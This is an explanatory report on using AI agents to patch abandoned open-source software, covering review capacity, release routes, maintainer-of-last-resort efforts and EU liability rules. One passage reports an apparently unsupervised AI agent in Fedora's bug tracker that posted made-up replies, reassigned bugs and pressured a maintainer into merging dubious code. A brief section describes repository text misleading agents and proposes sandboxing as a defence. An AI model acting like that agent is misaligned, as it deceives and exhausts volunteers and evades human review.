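| Bad patches approved | 1 | 14 |
| Share of approved patches that are bad | 2% | 7% |

The quick reviews lower the share of bad patches only from 10% to 7%. But because a person approved all 194 patches that passed, users will reasonably assume that the reviews caught more of the bad ones than they did.

People also tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it closely enough, a habit known as automation bias. Agents' patches seem likely to encourage it, because they are tidy, come with confident explanations and are usually right. Jarrett tells CyberScoop that for 90% of patches the human check might just be asking whether the automated cross-check "looked good", so that people could concentrate on the rest. This would save a lot of time, but the person would add almost nothing to the review of those 90%, so it would be more honest to say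 that a machine approved them.

An incident at Fedora, a Linux distribution, shows how persistence can wear a reviewer down. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that in May 2026 a Fedora developer found an apparently unsupervised AI agent working in the project's bug tracker. It had reassigned bugs and posted made-up replies. It had also submitted pull requests to several upstream projects, which accepted some of them, and had got questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote publicly to the holder of the account the agent was using. According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, the holder replied that someone had compromised his credentials. Fedora then revoked the account's group privileges.

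The Anaconda maintainer raised objections to the patch, and the agent answered each with another generated justification until, in Williamson's account, the maintainer was overwhelmed and merged it. This is a different problem from automation bias, because the maintainer had not simply trusted the patch. A long technical reply costs an agent a few cents, while a volunteer may need twenty minutes to find out what is wrong with it. After several rounds, merging the patch becomes the easiest way to end the conversation. A project can protect itself by closing a proposal after two failed attempts and by requiring each objection to be answered with a test that anyone can run.

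Tiredness makes all of this more likely. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern in a Linux Foundation survey. The OpenJS Foundation's security team, which issues CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, stopped all work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to let people rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up and that the team still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far. A planned break seems much safer than having exhausted people approve patches.

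A programme can measure how carefully its reviewers read by adding known bad patches to its queue, with the reviewers' consent and a block that prevents release. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few patches the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Repeating the test every month would show whether the rate falls as the queue grows.

### Rationing review

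An hour of review is worth most where a bad patch would do a lot of damage and the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing it:

value of an hour = chance the patch is bad × chance the reviewer notices × damage if it ships / hours needed

Suppose a patch for a small charting package takes two hours to review and has a 10% chance of being bad, in which case it would cause $50,000 of damage across all its users. If the reviewer catches 60% of bad patches, each hour of review prevents an average of $1,500 of damage. A patch for a login library takes six hours to review and has only a 3% chance of being bad, but a bad one would cause $2 million of damage. At the same catch rate, each hour spent on it prevents an average of $6,000 of damage, so the reviewer should check it first even though it is probably fine.

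Nobody will know these numbers for thousands of packages. Four things that are easier to observe can stand in for them:

- Reach is how many people and programs use the package. It affects the damage.
- Privilege is what the code can get at if it goes wrong, such as passwords, encryption keys or the whole machine. It also affects the damage.
- Size is how many lines, functions and files the patch changes. It affects the chance of a mistake.
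- Strength of evidence is which checks the patch passed when somebody other than its author ran them. It affects the chance of a mistake too.

It is safer to judge damage and doubt separately than to add up points for all four, because in a total, a low score for size could cancel out a high score for privilege. Debian's OpenSSL change, for example, removed just two lines but made encryption keys guessable.

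As a starting point, a programme could treat damage as high if the package is among the thousand most used in its registry, runs with administrator rights, or handles passwords or keys. It could treat doubt as high if the patch changes more than one function, a required check didn't run, or the old and new versions behave differently on harmless input. The table applies these rules to 200 patches a week. The number of patches in each group is invented, and we assume each review takes two hours.

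| Damage | Doubt | Patches | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 140 | A person audits one in ten, chosen at random | 28 |
| Low | High | 40 | The agent must split the patch or supply better evidence, then a person audits one in ten | 8 |
| High | Low | 12 | One person reviews each patch | 24 |
| High | High | 8 | Two people review each patch separately | 32 |

This takes 92 of the 100 available hours and leaves eight for emergencies. Within each group, reviewers should start with patches for flaws that attackers are already using. If the high-damage groups turn out larger than this, the programme should accept fewer patches rather than lower the standard for high damage to make the hours fit.

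The drawback is that nobody reads 162 of the patches released each week. The 18 weekly audits are the main protection against a systematic mistake in those patches, and at that rate a sample of 300 takes about 17 weeks to complete. Until the sample is complete, it would be prudent to release the unread patches slowly, or only to users who have agreed to take them.

Reach is also easy to underestimate, because registries can count public dependents but not private ones, such as a ministry's intranet or a researcher's script. The agent shouldn't supply any of the four measurements, since an attacker who controls its input could make a dangerous patch look routine.

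### Who reviews when there is no maintainer

The person best placed to review a patch to abandoned software is the maintainer, who has left. Former maintainers will sometimes agree to a few paid hours of review, and it is worth asking them first because an hour of their time may replace days of a stranger's.

Otherwise the best reviewers are probably developers whose own programs depend on the package. They know how they use it, have data to test it with, and suffer if the patch is bad. But each knows only one way of using it, so it helps to have two from unrelated projects. People who package software for Linux distributions are another good choice, because they already apply patches to code they didn't write. Security engineers can judge whether the flaw is closed, but they are less likely to know which odd behaviour users rely on. For high-damage packages, it is sensible to pair a security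 engineer with a developer who depends on the code.

Learning an unfamiliar package may take longer than reviewing the patch. One two-hour review for each of the 713 dead repositories in Nesbitt's survey would take 1,426 hours, less than one person's working year. If each reviewer first needed two days to learn the package, about the time the MDASH researchers spent on each project, that would add 11,408 hours, or more than six working years. A programme should therefore keep the same reviewers on each package and have them write down what they learn about its purpose and oddities.

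Sometimes no suitable person will agree to review a patch. If a bad patch to the package would do little damage and the evidence for the patch is strong, automatic checks and occasional audits may be enough. If the damage could be high, the programme shouldn't publish the patch as a finished fix. It can still warn users and help them isolate or remove the package, since neither requires anyone to vouch for new code.

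## Releasing a fix when the maintainer is gone

A patch can pass every check and still protect nobody if the only person who could publish it has left.

### Why a fork reaches so few users

Anyone may publish a repaired fork of an open-source package, but the fork needs a new name. No existing program depends on a package with that name, so the fork has no users when it is released.

Suppose 200 packages use an abandoned package directly, and 30,000 programs use those 200. The developers of each of the 200 packages have to hear about the fork, decide to trust it, change the name in their code and publish a release. Until they do, the 30,000 programs keep installing the faulty original. Automatic update tools rarely help, because they normally look for a newer version under the same name. Some package managers, including npm, let a program's owner substitute one package for another anywhere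 among its dependencies, which is the fastest fix for a company that knows it has the problem.

*Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?* (Robertson, 2026) describes how PHP_CodeSniffer, a tool that checks whether PHP code follows a set of style rules, nearly lost its name. In December 2023 its maintainer, Juliette Reinders Folmer, wrote that she could add code to the repository but had no login for Packagist or PEAR, the registries that delivered the tool to users. She asked Squizlabs, which controlled the repository, to move it to a new organisation. By her account Squizlabs declined, so she forked it. The package kept its name in Composer, PHP's package manager, and existing users didn't have to switch. A fork can keep the package name only if whoever controls that name cooperates, so this approach doesn't help when that person has vanished. Robertson advises projects to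 train people in advance to approve a fix, publish it and recover the accounts.

A published release may still not reach running systems. Many companies run software from container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and an image keeps its old packages until somebody rebuilds it. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* describes an analysis of more than 750,000 such images over six years. Security updates were often held up, leaving known flaws exposed for weeks or even permanently.

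### Fixes that never got into a release

Some security fixes need no new patch because maintainers have already added them to the main code, but not to the latest release. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, calls these backport gaps, because backporting a fix means applying it to an earlier version than the one under development. He said in early November that his scans for these gaps had returned thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects.

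The true number could be much lower, because a scan doesn't confirm that the released version contains the faulty code. But Nisimi found his most severe cases easily because the note attached to each change named a GitHub security advisory, and attackers can run the same search.

Nisimi thinks most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw but had to copy the fix to a release by hand. Some projects had a label for changes that needed backporting but never used it. In others, the automation didn't work properly. Small teams also tend to spend their time on features rather than release tooling.

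Applying unreleased fixes to the latest release seems an especially good task for an agent, which can find them by comparing that release with the main code. Someone who knew the project has already accepted each fix, so a reviewer mostly has to check that it still works in the older code. Publishing everything in the repository would be riskier, because the main code may contain half-finished features. This doesn't solve the problem of the missing account, but anyone who manages to publish a fork should look for such fixes before asking an agent to write new ones.

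### Getting control of the old name

The most effective solution is for the registry to transfer the abandoned package's name to someone else, since users would then receive the fix as an ordinary update. Registries have become reluctant to do this. According to Nesbitt's *How Open Source Projects Change Hands* (2026), npm used to mediate for four weeks between the owner and the person who wanted the name. It suspended the process in February 2021 after transferring a package by mistake, and now refuses to transfer a name "simply because another user wants the name". The Rust registry, crates.io, dropped its mediation policy in 2024. Its team reasoned that the number of requests grows with the registry and that most requests fail, and noted that PyPI's staff couldn't keep up with theirs.

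The registries' caution is sensible, though it frustrates people who have a good fix. A mistaken transfer lets a stranger send code to every user of the package, most of whom will install it without noticing the change of owner. Silence is also poor evidence that an owner has gone for good. It would be safer for registries to leave the name with its owner and show a warning on the package's page, with a link to a fork that somebody has checked.

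Linux distributions can act more freely because they control their own copies. *How Open Source Projects Change Hands* explains that Debian has one formal status for orphaned packages and another for packages that a volunteer intends to salvage from a present but inactive maintainer. Homebrew and nixpkgs each keep all their package definitions in one shared repository, so a newcomer can take over a package through an ordinary pull request.

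Fedora's *Non-responsive maintainer policy* requires a volunteer to first check whether the maintainer is on vacation, file a bug asking for a response, and ask on the developers' mailing list whether anyone knows how to reach the maintainer. After seven days, the volunteer can take the case to FESCo, Fedora's engineering committee. Fedora also has a faster procedure for urgent cases such as security updates, which requires the volunteer to explain the urgency and list every attempt at contact.

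These procedures work only if volunteers use them. *Dealing with Dormant Packages* (Tille, 2025) describes Bug of the Day, a Debian effort meant partly to attract newcomers. Participants fixed many packages that their maintainers hadn't touched for over five years, and removed some that hardly anyone needed. Tille suggests letting any Debian developer upload a fix to any package unless its maintainer has opted out. That would suit small security patches well, but it would also remove a check that sometimes catches mistakes.

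Distributions often backport the fix to the old version instead of moving users to a new one. This avoids the silent changes that come with an upgrade, but security scanners that check only version numbers can't detect the fix. CyberDefenders' *Backporting* gives the example of a memory flaw in PHP 5.3 that Red Hat fixed without changing the version number. Such a scanner still reports that version as vulnerable, and someone who trusts the report may waste days on a flaw that is already fixed.

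A distribution's patch doesn't change the package on npm or PyPI, so developers who install it from there stay exposed.

### Private patches and vendor forks

A company can always patch its own copy without anyone's permission and have the fix running the same day. But it then has to keep that copy up to date, and every other user of the package still has the flaw. If a hundred companies do this, each has to do the same work, and some will get it wrong.

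Companies can also pay a vendor to maintain old software. Glass, Lorenc and Lewandowski describe one such service in *Introducing Chainguard EmeritOSS*. It covers mature projects whose maintainers have stepped away, starting with Kaniko, a tool for building container images that Google announced in June 2025 it would archive. Chainguard then added Kubeapps and ingress-nginx, which help people run programs on clusters of computers. The company forks each project, updates its dependencies to remove known flaws and publishes new releases. It doesn't add features or respond to most issues and proposals.

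The forks are free as source code, but customers have to pay for a finished container image or package. Chainguard argues elsewhere that almost nobody builds dependencies from source, so the free version of EmeritOSS probably protects far fewer people than the paid one. The free source code is still useful because another volunteer or distribution can build on it.

Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five larger efforts that appeared within two months in 2026, including Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and Athena, from Chainguard. Chainguard's security chief told him that banks had used AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Financial companies formed an alliance, OSERA, which plans to contract vendors to patch older versions for 12 or 24 months. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* warns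 that so many separate efforts could produce incompatible fixes, tie customers to one supplier and concentrate risk in a few companies. OSERA is itself another effort, but its founders want any vendor's fixes to follow shared standards.

| Route | Who has to agree | What users have to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old account publishes the fix | The owner | Install an ordinary update | The owner may be unreachable |
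| Registry transfers the name | The registry | Install an ordinary update | Rarely possible, and dangerous if the new owner is dishonest |
| Linux distribution patches its copy | The distribution's developers | Install an ordinary system update | Doesn't help people who use the registry |
| Vendor fork | Nobody | Switch packages, and often pay | Rival forks may fix different flaws |
| Private patch | Nobody | Build and maintain a copy | Protects one organisation |
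| Maintainer of last resort | Nobody, though users have to trust it | Switch to the shared fork | One break-in could affect every package |

It makes sense to spend a few days trying to reach the owner, even if a reply is unlikely. Adding a second publisher takes the owner ten minutes and can help users more than a year of publicity for a fork.

### Chainguard's proposal for a maintainer of last resort

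A maintainer of last resort is a body that forks, fixes and publishes a package when its own maintainers can't be reached or can't act. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc predicts that without one, people who find and patch flaws will have nowhere to send their fixes, so they will post them on blogs or in obscure forks. Three companies might then publish three repaired versions of the same logging library, each fixing different flaws, and users would have to guess which one to trust.

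His alternative has five steps:

1. A central response team tries to reach the maintainer. If nobody answers, or the maintainer can't fix the flaw in time, the body steps in.
2. It creates a single official fork, so that nobody has to choose between rivals.
3. Its staff write a patch or, more often, check the one that came with the report.
4. They publish finished builds on the usual registries, with digital signatures and a list of the components inside, and handle later flaw reports for the package.
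5. They announce when support will end. If the original maintainer returns or a suitable successor appears before then, they hand the package back.

Deciding when the body should step in is the hardest part to get right. Lorenc doesn't know whether it should wait a week or a month, and thinks the wait should depend on how severe the flaw is and whether the maintainer has responded in the past. He wants fixed rules so that nobody has to argue about each case under pressure. Fixed rules would also help maintainers, because someone taking a two-week holiday can plan around a published deadline but can't predict when a stranger will decide the project looks dead.

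Returning a package to its old maintainer also needs rules, because someone who claims to be that maintainer may be an attacker with a stolen account. Lorenc suggests a review period before the handover. During that period, it would be sensible for the fork's staff to keep publishing and for the returning maintainer to propose changes like anyone else.

Lorenc would at first fix only the latest version of each package, to keep the work manageable. He admits that this is probably not enough, since much important software runs on old versions. Users of those versions would have to upgrade to get the fix and accept whatever else had changed. Users who ignore the end date will be relying on abandoned software again, under a name that makes it sound safe.

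Chainguard said it would start such a service itself and, if the service worked, move it to a neutral organisation. The company sells maintained versions of open-source software, so it has a commercial reason to support the idea, but it also has more relevant experience than most critics.

### Akrites

On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects, announced Akrites, a similar plan with much bigger backers. Its founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Chainguard and several banks. A shared team receives reports of flaws in critical open-source software, removes duplicates, prepares fixes and coordinates disclosure. Most of its work concerns projects that have maintainers. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort and deliver fixes to the latest version.

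In the open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founding members commit to judging success by how many systems receive a patch rather than by how many patches they publish. That is the right measure for abandoned software, where a published patch may reach very few systems, but it is much harder to collect because nobody has a list of everyone who runs a given package.

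By August, the plans were more concrete. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member must contribute a fee and between one and ten engineers, so the roughly 20 founding members would supply between 20 and 200 engineers. The platform builds on VINCE, an existing system for coordinating flaw reports, and adds AI models to find duplicate reports and write patches. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' technical chief, said that thousands of reports had already arrived and that about 30% were duplicates. He expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September, after a security audit.

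By early December, there seems to have been no public confirmation that the platform had opened, and no announcement of an Akrites fix for an abandoned package. Akrites may be working confidentially, since it treats secrecy about unfixed flaws as essential. But a maintainer of last resort has to publish its forks for anyone to use them, so the lack of published forks suggests that this part of the plan has barely begun. For now, patching programmes should not count on Akrites to release their fixes.

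### Objections on the oss-security list

Akrites angered some of the people it hopes to help. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a thread on the public mailing list oss-security, Schwartz (2026) objected on 31 July that the Linux Foundation was offering to replace exhausted volunteers after failing to fund them for twenty years. He had heard that Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of any project that didn't fix flaws "fast enough". He also quoted a new policy from pkgconf, a tool that helps programmers build software against libraries. The pkgconf maintainers allow forks under a different name, as their licence requires, but threaten to ban any organisation that calls pkgconf unmaintained or claims to be its maintainer of last resort.

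On 3 August Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Schwartz had misunderstood the plan. According to the announcement, the last-resort role applies only to packages with no active maintainer, and other fixes will go to the original projects on their maintainers' terms.

Wheeler is right about the announcement, but Pipping, who maintains libexpat, pointed out that everything now depends on what "active" means, and asked how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive. The concern is reasonable, because Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites and its proposal covers maintainers who answer but can't produce a fix in time. Schwartz's description fits that proposal quite well, though not Akrites' published plan.

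The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman suggested that Akrites might use the method in Nesbitt's *Weekend at Bernies* (2026), the first edition of his survey of critical packages. The method is useful for drawing up a list in advance, but it misjudges or fails to classify too many projects to be the only trigger. A better rule would combine the list with a direct attempt to contact the maintainer and a fixed waiting period, much as Fedora does.

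Shepherd raised the question of whether a fork can use the original project's name. A licence that lets anyone fork a project doesn't necessarily let them present the fork as the original, even if the maintainer has gone quiet. Akrites could avoid most of this dispute by publishing its forks under its own names and describing itself only as their maintainer. Even pkgconf's maintainers accept this approach. But users would have to switch to the forks by hand, which makes this one of the least effective ways to release a fix.

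Others worried that Akrites would duplicate existing work. Several people on the list already help Linux distributions prepare fixes before disclosure, and one asked whether Akrites would compete with them. Coopersmith answered that the distributions' private list handles only the last stage, when a fix exists and packagers need early access to it. Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, agreed and said Akrites would use existing channels. He added that by default his team will confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything. That should spare maintainers a lot of work if Akrites does it well.

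Bachmeyer accepted that maintaining forks for companies is legitimate and said distributions already do something similar, but he found Akrites' manner hostile. He also reminded the list that an attacker had once used complaints about an unmaintained project to gain control of it.

### How attackers take over trusted channels

That project was xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Its maintainer had worked on it for many years and was tired. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes over a long period, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many servers. The programmer Andres Freund found the backdoor by chance that March, while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower.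 Most distributions hadn't yet put the bad versions into their stable releases.

Someone who honestly wants to rescue abandoned software would at first behave much like Jia Tan. Both would say that the maintainer needs help, offer good patches and ask for the right to publish. Glass and colleagues cite xz as a reason to give tired maintainers a safe organisation to hand their work to. That could help, but only if the organisation checks its own staff more carefully than xz's maintainer could check a volunteer.

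The Shai-Hulud worm spread through the accounts of developers who had only installed a malicious package. According to TechIntelPro's *Orca Security Report Reveals Widespread AI Credential Leaks and Persistent Log4Shell Exposure*, the worm's second version stole login keys for npm and GitHub, then used them to publish more malicious packages. Each infected developer could then infect the users of their own packages. Orca Security counts more than 796 affected npm packages, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads, and 14,000 exposed secrets at 487 organisations.

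A maintainer of last resort would be an attractive target for both kinds of attack. Suppose it looks after 500 packages and signs them all with one key. An attacker who steals the key can send malicious code to the users of all 500, and those users have learned to install its fixes quickly. Without the central body, the attacker would have to break into hundreds of separate accounts. Lorenc, who proposed such a body, thinks that users would be about as badly off as before if it merely fell behind, but that a breach would leave them worse off than if it had never been built. He seems right about a serious breach, so a body that can't afford good security shouldn't start.

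### Limiting what an agent or a stolen key can do

Text in a repository can mislead an agent into doing something its operators never intended. The agent that writes patches should therefore work in an environment that contains no passwords, has little or no network access and is deleted when the job is done. It needs permission to propose a change, but not to merge or publish one. If attackers fool it, the result is a bad proposal that still has to pass the checks.

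A digital signature lets users verify that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signing key should be kept in a dedicated device or service that signs a release only after the required approvals. Two people should have to approve a release if a bad one would do a lot of damage. If each package has its own key, a stolen key exposes one package rather than 500, provided the keys aren't all protected by the same password.

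Reproducible builds can show that a signed file matches the public source code, which a signature can't. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Two independent groups build each release and compare the results. If an attacker has tampered with one group's build machine, the files will differ.

In the xz attack, an essential part of the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the repository. Rebuilding the archive from the repository would have exposed the difference. People hadn't worried about such differences because release archives often contain extra generated files, so a maintainer of last resort should publish archives with no unexplained files. Reproducible builds don't help when the malicious code is in the repository itself, so reviewers still have to find it there.

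A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code, build system and instructions produced a file. It could stop a worm like Shai-Hulud from publishing with a stolen registry login, because a file made on the attacker's machine would have no valid record from the official build system. But this works only if users' tools reject files without a valid record. An attacker who can change the source or the build system may still obtain a valid record for malicious code.

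These measures take little work compared with expert review, and an agent can do much of the setup, but people should still decide who holds the keys.

### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout sends the new version to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing breaks. The chance that a fault shows up in the first group is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *f* is the share of installations that the fault affects and *n* is the number in the group. If a fault hits 1 installation in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 1,000, and a 95% chance in a group of 3,000. In a million installations, the same fault would hit about 1,000. Stopping after the first 3,000 limits the damage to about three.

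But somebody has to notice the problem and report it. The last column of the table gives the chances if only one affected user in ten does so.

| Size of first group | Every affected user reports the fault | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Users won't report a fault they don't notice, however large the group is. The rainfall researcher whose program silently skipped old files wouldn't have reported anything. Some users in the first group should therefore run both versions on their own data and compare the results automatically. The group should also include different kinds of users. Volunteers for early releases are often developers with new machines and recent files, so they may never encounter a fault that affects files from 1985.

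Waiting leaves everyone outside the first group with the flaw. Suppose a million installations each face a 2% chance of attack per year, or about 55 attacks a day in total. Suppose also that one patch in twenty contains a fault that breaks 1 installation in 1,000. Holding the patch back for a day to look for that fault prevents 50 broken installations on average. If an attack does ten times as much harm as a breakage, as in the earlier examples, the delay isn't worth it. If the chance of attack is only 0.1% a year, there are about three attacks a day, and the delay is worthwhile.

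A much smaller group will probably reveal a common fault. One that affects a tenth of installations would break 100,000 of them, but it has a 96% chance of appearing in a group of just 30. For an urgent fix, it makes sense to start with a few dozen varied users, wait a few hours and then expand the release quickly. A fix for a flaw that nobody is attacking can stay with a group of 3,000 for several days. Releasing a fix even to a small group may show attackers where the flaw is, so anyone who wants the fix early should be able to install it.

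Most registries don't offer a version to a random share of users, but a publisher can mark the first release as a preview, which most tools won't install unless the user asks for it. Companies can also stage their own updates by installing a new version on a few machines first or by waiting several days after each release. According to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, half of organisations use some third-party libraries within a day of release. They get security fixes quickly, but they are also the first to install a malicious version. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days for ordinary updates but install urgent fixes sooner if their source has passed the signature and provenance checks.

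Rollback means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. Withdrawing a bad release from a registry stops most new installations, but it doesn't remove copies people already have. Rolling back also reopens the flaw, whose location is now public, so the publisher should have a filter or another temporary protection ready and aim to release a corrected patch within hours. Someone should also test the rollback before the release, because the old version may be unable to read files that the new version has written.

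The publisher needs to decide in advance what will stop a rollout. For a first group of 3,000, the rule might be to stop after one confirmed case of lost data or three similar reports of any other problem. The release notes should also give a working address for complaints, and a person has to watch it throughout the rollout.

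## Who answers when a patch breaks something

Even a careful rollout will sometimes let a bad patch through, and then somebody has to repair the damage and pay for it. Who must do this depends on several contracts and laws.

Suppose an abandoned C library reads and writes patient files for hospitals. An attacker can use a very long field in a file to overflow the memory reserved for it. An agent fixes this by keeping only the first 255 characters of each field. The attack no longer works, the old tests pass, and volunteers publish the result as a free fork. A company that sells hospital software switches to the fork, and a hospital in the European Union installs the company's next update.

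Some patients' allergy lists are among the few fields longer than 255 characters. Whenever a nurse edits one of those patients' files, the software saves the shortened list over the full one. After eleven days, 400 files are damaged, and a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic that was cut from the end of her list. She becomes seriously ill.

| Party | Part in the failure | What it could have done |
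|---|---|---|
| Original author | Left the library in 2019 | Given someone else the right to publish, or marked the project as closed |
| Company that made the model | Supplied the model behind the agent | Trained the model to warn users when a fix discards data |
| Operator of the agent | Ran the agent and accepted its patch | Compared the old and new versions on files with long fields |
| Publisher of the fork | Released the patch | Stated the new limit in the release notes and released in stages |
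| Registry | Stored the file | Very little before the first complaint |
| Software vendor | Built the fork into its product | Tested the update on realistic patient files |
| Hospital | Installed the update everywhere at once | Tried it on one ward first |

The operator and the vendor could have prevented the failure most easily. The vendor also had realistic patient files to test with, which the volunteers probably lacked. But legal responsibility is divided differently, because it depends mostly on who sold what to whom.

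### What a licence's disclaimer covers

Nearly every open-source licence contains a disclaimer. Under the MIT licence, one of the most common, users get the software "as is", without any warranty, and agree that its authors aren't liable for damages. Hardly anyone would publish a free library if a hospital could sue them for millions over it. The fork carries the same licence, so its publisher has the same protection.

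In many countries the licence's disclaimer can't excuse deliberate harm or gross negligence, which means care that falls far below any acceptable standard. It also doesn't bind people who never accepted the licence, such as the patient. She could try to sue the author, but she would have to convince a court that a volunteer who left in 2019 still owed her a duty of care. Her case against the fork's publisher would be a little stronger, especially if the volunteers had advertised the fork as safe for hospitals.

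The model's developer has a contract only with the agent's operator. Such contracts usually make the operator responsible for checking the output and cap damages, so even the operator would probably recover little from the developer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that companies supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. The heaviest duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who market a product under their own name. Here the manufacturer is the software vendor, assuming its product isn't legally a medical device. Medical devices have separate rules.

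Companies that sell products containing abandoned code will be legally responsible for looking after it. A manufacturer must take due care with every component it uses, including free ones. One suggested check, which an abandoned library would fail, is whether the component gets regular security updates. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer, fix it, and share the fix. If the library is abandoned, there may be nobody to receive the report, but the manufacturer must still deal with the flaw. This duty lasts for at least five years, or for as long as people are expected to use the product if that is shorter.

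People who give software away have far fewer duties. The table draws on the act and on *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance the European Commission published in July.

| Role | Position under the act |
|---|---|
| Someone who contributes a patch to another person's project | No duties |
| An individual who publishes a free fork without making money from it | Outside the act |
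| A foundation or company that supports a free fork over time | Light duties as an "open-source software steward", and no fines |
| Anyone who charges for the fork | All the duties of a manufacturer |
| A registry that only hosts packages | No duties for the hosting |

A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some attacks and incidents. A maintainer of last resort would almost certainly count as a steward. If a company sells finished builds of a fork and also offers a free version, it is a manufacturer for the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one.

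The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance doesn't exempt organisations that give only incidental support. This matters to a company whose agent patches a hundred packages once each. The act defines stewards by their systematic and sustained support, so such a company probably isn't one. Writing a security policy would still be an easy precaution.

A person who changes someone else's product can also become its manufacturer. This happens if they supply the result commercially and the change is a "substantial modification", meaning that it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A security patch normally doesn't count if its only aim is to reduce risk, but an upgrade that adds features may. A rewrite is harder to classify because the purpose stays the same but new code can bring new risks, so anyone selling one should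 document why the risk hasn't risen. The patch to the hospital library was meant only to remove a flaw, so it probably wasn't a substantial modification, despite the harm it did.

### Reporting within 24 hours

One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that these duties also cover products that were already on the market.

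Severe incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. An incident can count as severe if it harms a product's ability to protect the integrity of sensitive data. The damaged allergy lists could therefore qualify even though nobody attacked the hospital, and the vendor would be wise to report the damage.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), notes that the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment, so companies have to prove it with their own records. As of September, the guide listed the act's dates as unchanged. The Commission's guidance isn't binding. The Commission is also trying to simplify EU digital law through its Digital Omnibus package,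 so anyone relying on these rules should check for amendments.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have matching national laws. The patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless.

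The patient's claim would be against the vendor. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't apply to the volunteers' fork. But a vendor that builds free code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. It can't rely on a disclaimer in its contract with the hospital, because no contract can limit an injured person's claim. Blaming the volunteers doesn't reduce its liability either. If they had sold the fork, the patient could also have claimed against them.

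The hospital can't claim anything for itself under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. It has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Suppose checking every file saved during the eleven days costs €500,000, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €100,000. The hospital then bears the other €400,000, unless it can avoid the cap or has insurance.

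The vendor could also be liable if it left the library unpatched. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect is a lack of security updates that the manufacturer was able to supply. If the vendor had left the overflow unfixed and an attacker had used it to alter the allergy lists, the patient could still have claimed. The directive doesn't require updates, but it gives vendors a good reason to patch abandoned components and test the patches properly.

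Old products will limit the new directive's effect for years. If the vendor put this software on the market in 2024, the 1985 directive probably still applies, even if the bad update arrives in 2027. A substantial modification would make the software a new product under the new rules, but a small patch usually won't count as one. According to the new directive's introduction, the old rules left it uncertain what counts as a product.

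### CrowdStrike and Delta

The United States has no general federal equivalent of these two EU laws. An American hospital would depend mainly on its contract and on state law. A court in Georgia is now considering who pays for a faulty update.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon software. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, as Stempel reported for Reuters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 90 minutes, but computers that kept crashing at startup often couldn't download the fix, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to 2LT International News, Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel.

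Delta sued CrowdStrike that October. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike skipped basic testing and staged deployment, and installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replied that its contract authorised it to update Delta's systems.

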